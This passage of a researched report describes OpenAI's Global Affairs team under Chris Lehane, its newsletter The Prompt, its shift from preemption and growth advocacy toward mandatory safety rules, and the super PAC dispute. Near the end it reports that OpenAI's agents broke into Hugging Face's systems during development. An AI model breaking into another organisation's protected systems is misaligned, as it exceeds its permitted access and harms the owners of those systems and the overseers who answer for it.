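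Nobody has publicly identified an editor of The Prompt. Chris Nicholson, a member of the Global Affairs staff, is a plausible contributor. According to his Forum biography, he "uses data and storytelling to document major AI use cases", which fairly describes many of the newsletter's items. He also hosts Forum events, including a conversation with Achiam whose transcript OpenAI published. None of this shows that he edits or writes the newsletter.

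### Who reads it

The Prompt is intended for people in and around government, as its "AI for DC" tag suggests. OpenAI also points a wider public to the newsletter by linking to it at the end of *Our approach to public policy*, the main policy page on its website.

OpenAI has not published the newsletter's subscriber count, and Reletter does not show it without a paid account. The few public signs suggest a small active audience. In June 2026, the five latest issues each had 8 to 12 of what appear to be likes and at most one comment. Reletter also listed the newsletter at number 171 in a Substack chart but did not specify the category.

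Likes are a poor measure of this newsletter's influence, because most subscribers read it by email and congressional staff have little reason to react in public. A few hundred readers in the right offices could matter more to OpenAI than a large general audience. There are no public figures on how many people open the emails or where they work, so it isn't known whether the newsletter has those readers.

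The Prompt advertises the OpenAI Forum, a separate community with its own events, in many issues. The Forum had more than 30,000 members in August 2025 and 60,000 by February 2026, but these figures don't measure the newsletter's readership, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many Forum members subscribe.

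## How have its tone and positions changed under Lehane?

In Lehane's first year and a half, Global Affairs wrote mostly about economic growth and competition with China. Safety became a main subject again in the spring of 2026, and by September Lehane was asking Congress for mandatory rules.

### Growth and competition in 2025

OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, with an introduction by Lehane, in January 2025. The company promised jobs from building data centres, among other benefits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, called the introduction "as condescending as I can remember" and complained of "politics-talk and corporate-speak". He expected a company to lobby for itself, but he wanted OpenAI to do it "with at least some style and grace".

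In March the White House was collecting comments on a new national AI strategy to replace President Biden's. Axios saw OpenAI's submission early and listed five main requests:

- preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws
- "balanced" rules on which AI technology American companies may export
- permission for AI to learn from copyrighted material
- investment in infrastructure
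- more use of AI by the government itself

Lehane told Axios that a reimagined US AI Safety Institute could test models under a voluntary arrangement, and that developers would in return get protection from liability under dozens of state laws. Less than two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for compulsory licences. Lehane also called copyright "a national security issue".

Axios wrote that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation and warning of dangers" to projecting confidence about the policies they needed to grow and beat China. Lehane more or less agreed, saying, "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity." But Axios was describing the whole industry, so Lehane's arrival can't be the only cause of the change.

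OpenAI was more accommodating in Europe, where the AI Act was already law. It signed the code of practice that accompanies the Act and says it was the first US company to do so.

The Prompt took up Chinese competition that June. OpenAI reported that Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, was offering governments in South-East Asia, the Middle East and Africa their own national AI systems, partly on Huawei hardware. It said the aim was "to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before American or European rivals could. That is a national security argument, but also a complaint about a competitor, since Chinese media were describing Zhipu's offer as China's answer to OpenAI for Countries.

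In the same issue, the team called itself "cautious optimists" and criticised people in the industry who were "scaring people without offering solutions". It accepted that some people would misuse AI and that some jobs would disappear. It mentioned losing control of AI only as something Hollywood had taught people to fear. In 2023, Altman and his co-founders had themselves raised the possibility of existential risk.

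### The return of safety in 2026

Jones (2026), in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*, reports that Lehane published his essay for midterm candidates on 19 January 2026. In the essay, Lehane offered a "third path" between "accelerationists", who leave everything to the market, and "doomer elites", who want a small group to control the technology. He proposed guaranteeing every American a basic level of access to AI before 2030, and a new kind of company in which the public would own about a third. He gave general safety rules half a sentence, in the item on protecting children, where he asked for a single national standard. He rejected slowing AI down, comparing it to Europe's approach and saying it leaves countries further behind.

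The tone had changed by 6 April, when OpenAI released the 13-page *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). OpenAI wrote that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as superintelligence approaches. Most of the paper is about the economy. But OpenAI also called for monitoring of risks such as loss of human control and misuse by governments, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pushes “people-first” AI policy as scrutiny of leadership grows* (2026) reported.

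Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety group that has often clashed with OpenAI, told Fortune that the paper was "a real improvement" on earlier ones (*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal*, 2026). He liked its suggestions on audits, incident reporting and government restrictions on certain uses of AI. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* was harsher, calling the paper "expressly engineered to appeal to the party that may sweep the midterms".

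Lehane also said AI companies had to get much better at discussing the technology, at a time when some of the industry's leaders were facing personal attacks (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*).

In May, the team endorsed bills in The Prompt for the first time. One was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require safer default settings and stronger parental controls for young users of social media. OpenAI quoted Lehane as saying "we can't repeat the mistakes made during the rise of social media". A year earlier, he had criticised state laws for assuming that AI is like social media.

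Engadget's *OpenAI endorses the Kids Online Safety Act* noted that OpenAI was facing many lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety when it endorsed the act (KOSA). Masnick (2026), in *OpenAI’s KOSA Endorsement Is Regulatory Capture With A Smiley Face*, rejected the idea that the endorsement was about child safety. KOSA mainly targets social media companies, so OpenAI probably gave up little by backing it.

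OpenAI's other endorsement, of Illinois SB 315, is better evidence of a change because the bill would require large frontier developers, including OpenAI, to undergo independent compliance audits.

In its June policy agenda, OpenAI went further and asked Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones. In March 2025, OpenAI had offered voluntary testing. It also wanted CAISI to track progress towards recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. OpenAI still wanted federal law to preempt state laws, but now only those on the same frontier risks, and only once "a comprehensive federal framework" was in place.

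OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) introduced a longer paper that set out the federal plan. The paper came out just after the White House issued an executive order on AI security, in the same week that Altman was meeting congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" stayed on hold after that, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The team covered the slowdown in an issue of The Prompt, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, under the heading "When progress requires pacing". It wrote that "our standards must rise, too" as capabilities advance.

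Lehane (2026) published the strongest text, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, on 9 September. He asked for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and for shared rules on when development should slow or stop. He wrote that "the greater risk now is waiting too long", whereas in March 2025 he had thought the greater risk might be missing the opportunity.

He also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them, and he said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four, so his endorsements could only help persuade Governor Newsom to sign them.

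### "Speed limits" and the 2028 memo

In November, Lehane gave the policy a slogan, "speed limits", meaning mandatory safeguards on the most powerful systems. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI planned to propose these safeguards and push harder for them in Congress. They described the proposals as a mix of new and repackaged ideas.

Lehane's memo "2028: The AI Election" appeared in Politico on 2 November and in The Prompt two days later. He compares the next presidential race to the 1932 race, when Franklin Roosevelt offered the New Deal. He returns to the third path from January, but now places it between those who would let AI advance "without speed limits" and "a self-appointed elite". He wants humans to stay in control "even as machines exceed human capabilities". He also insists that AI is a machine without a soul or feelings, and reports that 81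 percent of voters agree it couldn't have a soul.

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies corporate power in AI, saw a marked shift from the previous year's agenda of faster development and fewer regulatory barriers. But she objected to the comparison with Roosevelt, according to *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. She argued that the New Deal used state power to benefit the public, while a private company wrote this memo to promote policies that would benefit itself.

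On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step up, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reported (Constantin, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" of his own the same day, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

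OpenAI had already raised the idea of a limit in its 2023 post on superintelligence, which included an agreed cap on how fast capability grows each year. But in 2023 OpenAI was worried about future systems, while in 2026 it was writing about models it had already built and had trouble containing. Its remedies are also more ordinary now: audits, incident reports and tests by an existing agency, rather than the international inspectorate the 2023 post called for. OpenAI also now discusses safety alongside jobs, electricity bills and competition with China, three subjects the 2023 post hardly mentioned.

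### Reverse federalism

Congress did not pass the preemption that OpenAI asked for in March 2025, so Lehane turned to the states. He told Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, that he planned to get several big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard", which Congress could later adopt. His model was data privacy, where industry lobbyists secured nearly identical state laws while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because people could not sue over violations.

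The first two AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but add little legal liability. Bordelon writes that the laws "largely reflect the company's preferred policies" and followed "substantial input from OpenAI lobbyists".

New York's RAISE Act changed a good deal after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The version passed then would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, found only "minor but meaningful" differences between the amended act and California's law. The amendments also delayed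 the act's start to January 2027, according to San Francisco Public Press, which attributes the similarity of the two laws to "industry intervention".

This is decent evidence that lobbying mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to OpenAI. San Francisco Public Press writes about large technology firms in general, and Lehane has an interest in claiming success. Nobody has published a draft that shows which clauses OpenAI asked for and got. Lehane told Bordelon that these states were going to regulate anyway and the only question was how.

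It is also unclear how early OpenAI supported the laws it now praises. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but according to Terms.Law (2026), Anthropic was the only major lab to endorse SB 53 in 2025. Both can be true if OpenAI began to support the bill after it had passed, or if it helped to shape the text without endorsing it.

According to Terms.Law, Anthropic backs a stronger bill in each new state so that each law raises expectations for the next, while OpenAI wants states to converge on one standard. The difference has narrowed. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill even though it added audits to the California model, then supported independent audits in Massachusetts. Lehane now says that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

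The Illinois endorsement was a reversal for OpenAI, which had earlier supported another bill in the state that would have shielded AI companies from liability. It dropped its support for that bill after employees expressed disappointment, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

### The super PAC dispute

Many critics judge OpenAI's policy texts against the record of Leading the Future, a super PAC friendly to the AI industry. According to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna have given it $25 million, about a third of the $75 million it had raised by June 2026. In 2025 the super PAC and its affiliate Build American AI spent $10 million on a campaign for preemption. Leading the Future has also spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

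OpenAI responded on 1 June: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It said that it had not donated to any super PAC, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that it does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. It also condemned astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

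Transformer argued that OpenAI had left out Lehane's role as one of a group that advised on setting up the super PAC, Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, had also told Transformer by text that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said the super PAC's founders consulted Lehane in 2025 but that he has "no current involvement".

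Leamer's message is awkward for OpenAI, but he may have been using the company's name loosely to mean Brockman, and no published record shows a payment from the company. Lehane's early role is undisputed. OpenAI also has a perception problem that a statement can't easily fix. Dave Kasten, a policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say what "OpenAI wants" and then describe what the super PAC wants, "because it's funded by your C-suite". Obsolete quotes him as warning OpenAI's employees that people in Washington see Leading the Future, rather than Global Affairs, as the company's real voice.

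Those employees had already pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May, Transformer reported. Some were pleased with the June statement, which they could now show to congressional staff. In *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, Lovely (2026) later used internal Slack messages to describe the fight between Brockman and the staff.

Leading the Future has since moved closer to OpenAI's positions. It endorsed the RAISE Act, and Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon after OpenAI did. A critic could take this as a sign of coordination, but OpenAI's camp is clearly not the only one with influence. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given $25 million each, and another group backed by their firm opposed both bills.

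Lehane's past makes the denials harder to believe. In a critical profile, Transformer argued that he was using the strategy that had worked for the crypto industry, whose super PAC helped defeat candidates hostile to the industry in 2024. OpenAI has also been combative in its own name. Bordelon reported that it subpoenaed Calvin in 2025 over his work on California's safety law. Lehane has distanced himself from Leading the Future's methods and said that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

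### Economic research and advocacy

Lehane also faced criticism over OpenAI's economic research team, which reports to him, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces scrutiny over economic research as departures highlight publishing limits*. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four anonymous sources in reporting that at least two of the team's members left in 2025, partly because they thought the company had become reluctant to publish some kinds of work. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September and wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

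Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems. He came closer to defending the policy than to denying it. OpenAI also said that its economic research had expanded under Aaron Chatterji and remained rigorous. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED. Without the unpublished work, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI suppressed inconvenient findings or just had different priorities.

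### Why the tone changed

The change of administration explains the 2025 shift in tone and positions well. That March, Lehane told Axios, "Our work stream is intersecting with where the administration is going". The same explanation fits 2026 badly, because Trump was still president and his administration still largely resisted binding rules. On 8 September, the day before Lehane asked for such rules, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

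The midterms are a better explanation. Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August, and VandeHei and Allen describe the November campaign as an attempt "to get in sync with the new Washington", where they expected Democrats to win the House.

In 2025 OpenAI asked for copyrighted data, infrastructure and government customers. In September 2026 Lehane described strong safeguards as "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". OpenAI still wanted to sell AI, but by then it apparently thought that distrust was a bigger obstacle to sales than regulation.

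Opposition to data centres was part of that distrust. According to Lehane's memo, one in five advertisements from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centres by early October. He warned that backing a moratorium could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq", Stanciuc reported. He also wrote that OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese influence operations spreading claims that AI raises electricity bills. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding, and many Americans object to data centres independently of any Chinese influence.

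OpenAI responded to the opposition by offering agreements to host communities and renaming the sites "AI compute campuses". It published a post on responsible infrastructure on 5 November, two days after the election, according to its *Global Affairs* page. All this helps explain why Lehane writes so much about people having control over their lives, but it has less to do with mandatory tests for frontier models.

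Advances in the technology are probably the best explanation for those changes. The hacking incidents alone can't account for the timing, because the industrial policy paper and the Illinois endorsement both came before the July attack on Hugging Face. Lehane attributes the urgency to "rapidly advancing capabilities", which fits the whole sequence from April onwards.

Bores is sceptical of such explanations. He wrote in September that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He has reason to be hostile, since the super PAC spent money against him, but his scepticism also has some basis, because OpenAI had asked for preemption of state laws only eighteen months earlier.

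The incidents did affect the demands that followed. In September Lehane proposed requiring companies to give prompt written notice when their models, during development or testing, break into another organisation's protected systems and access, alter or destroy what is there. OpenAI's agents had done much the same to Hugging Face two months earlier.
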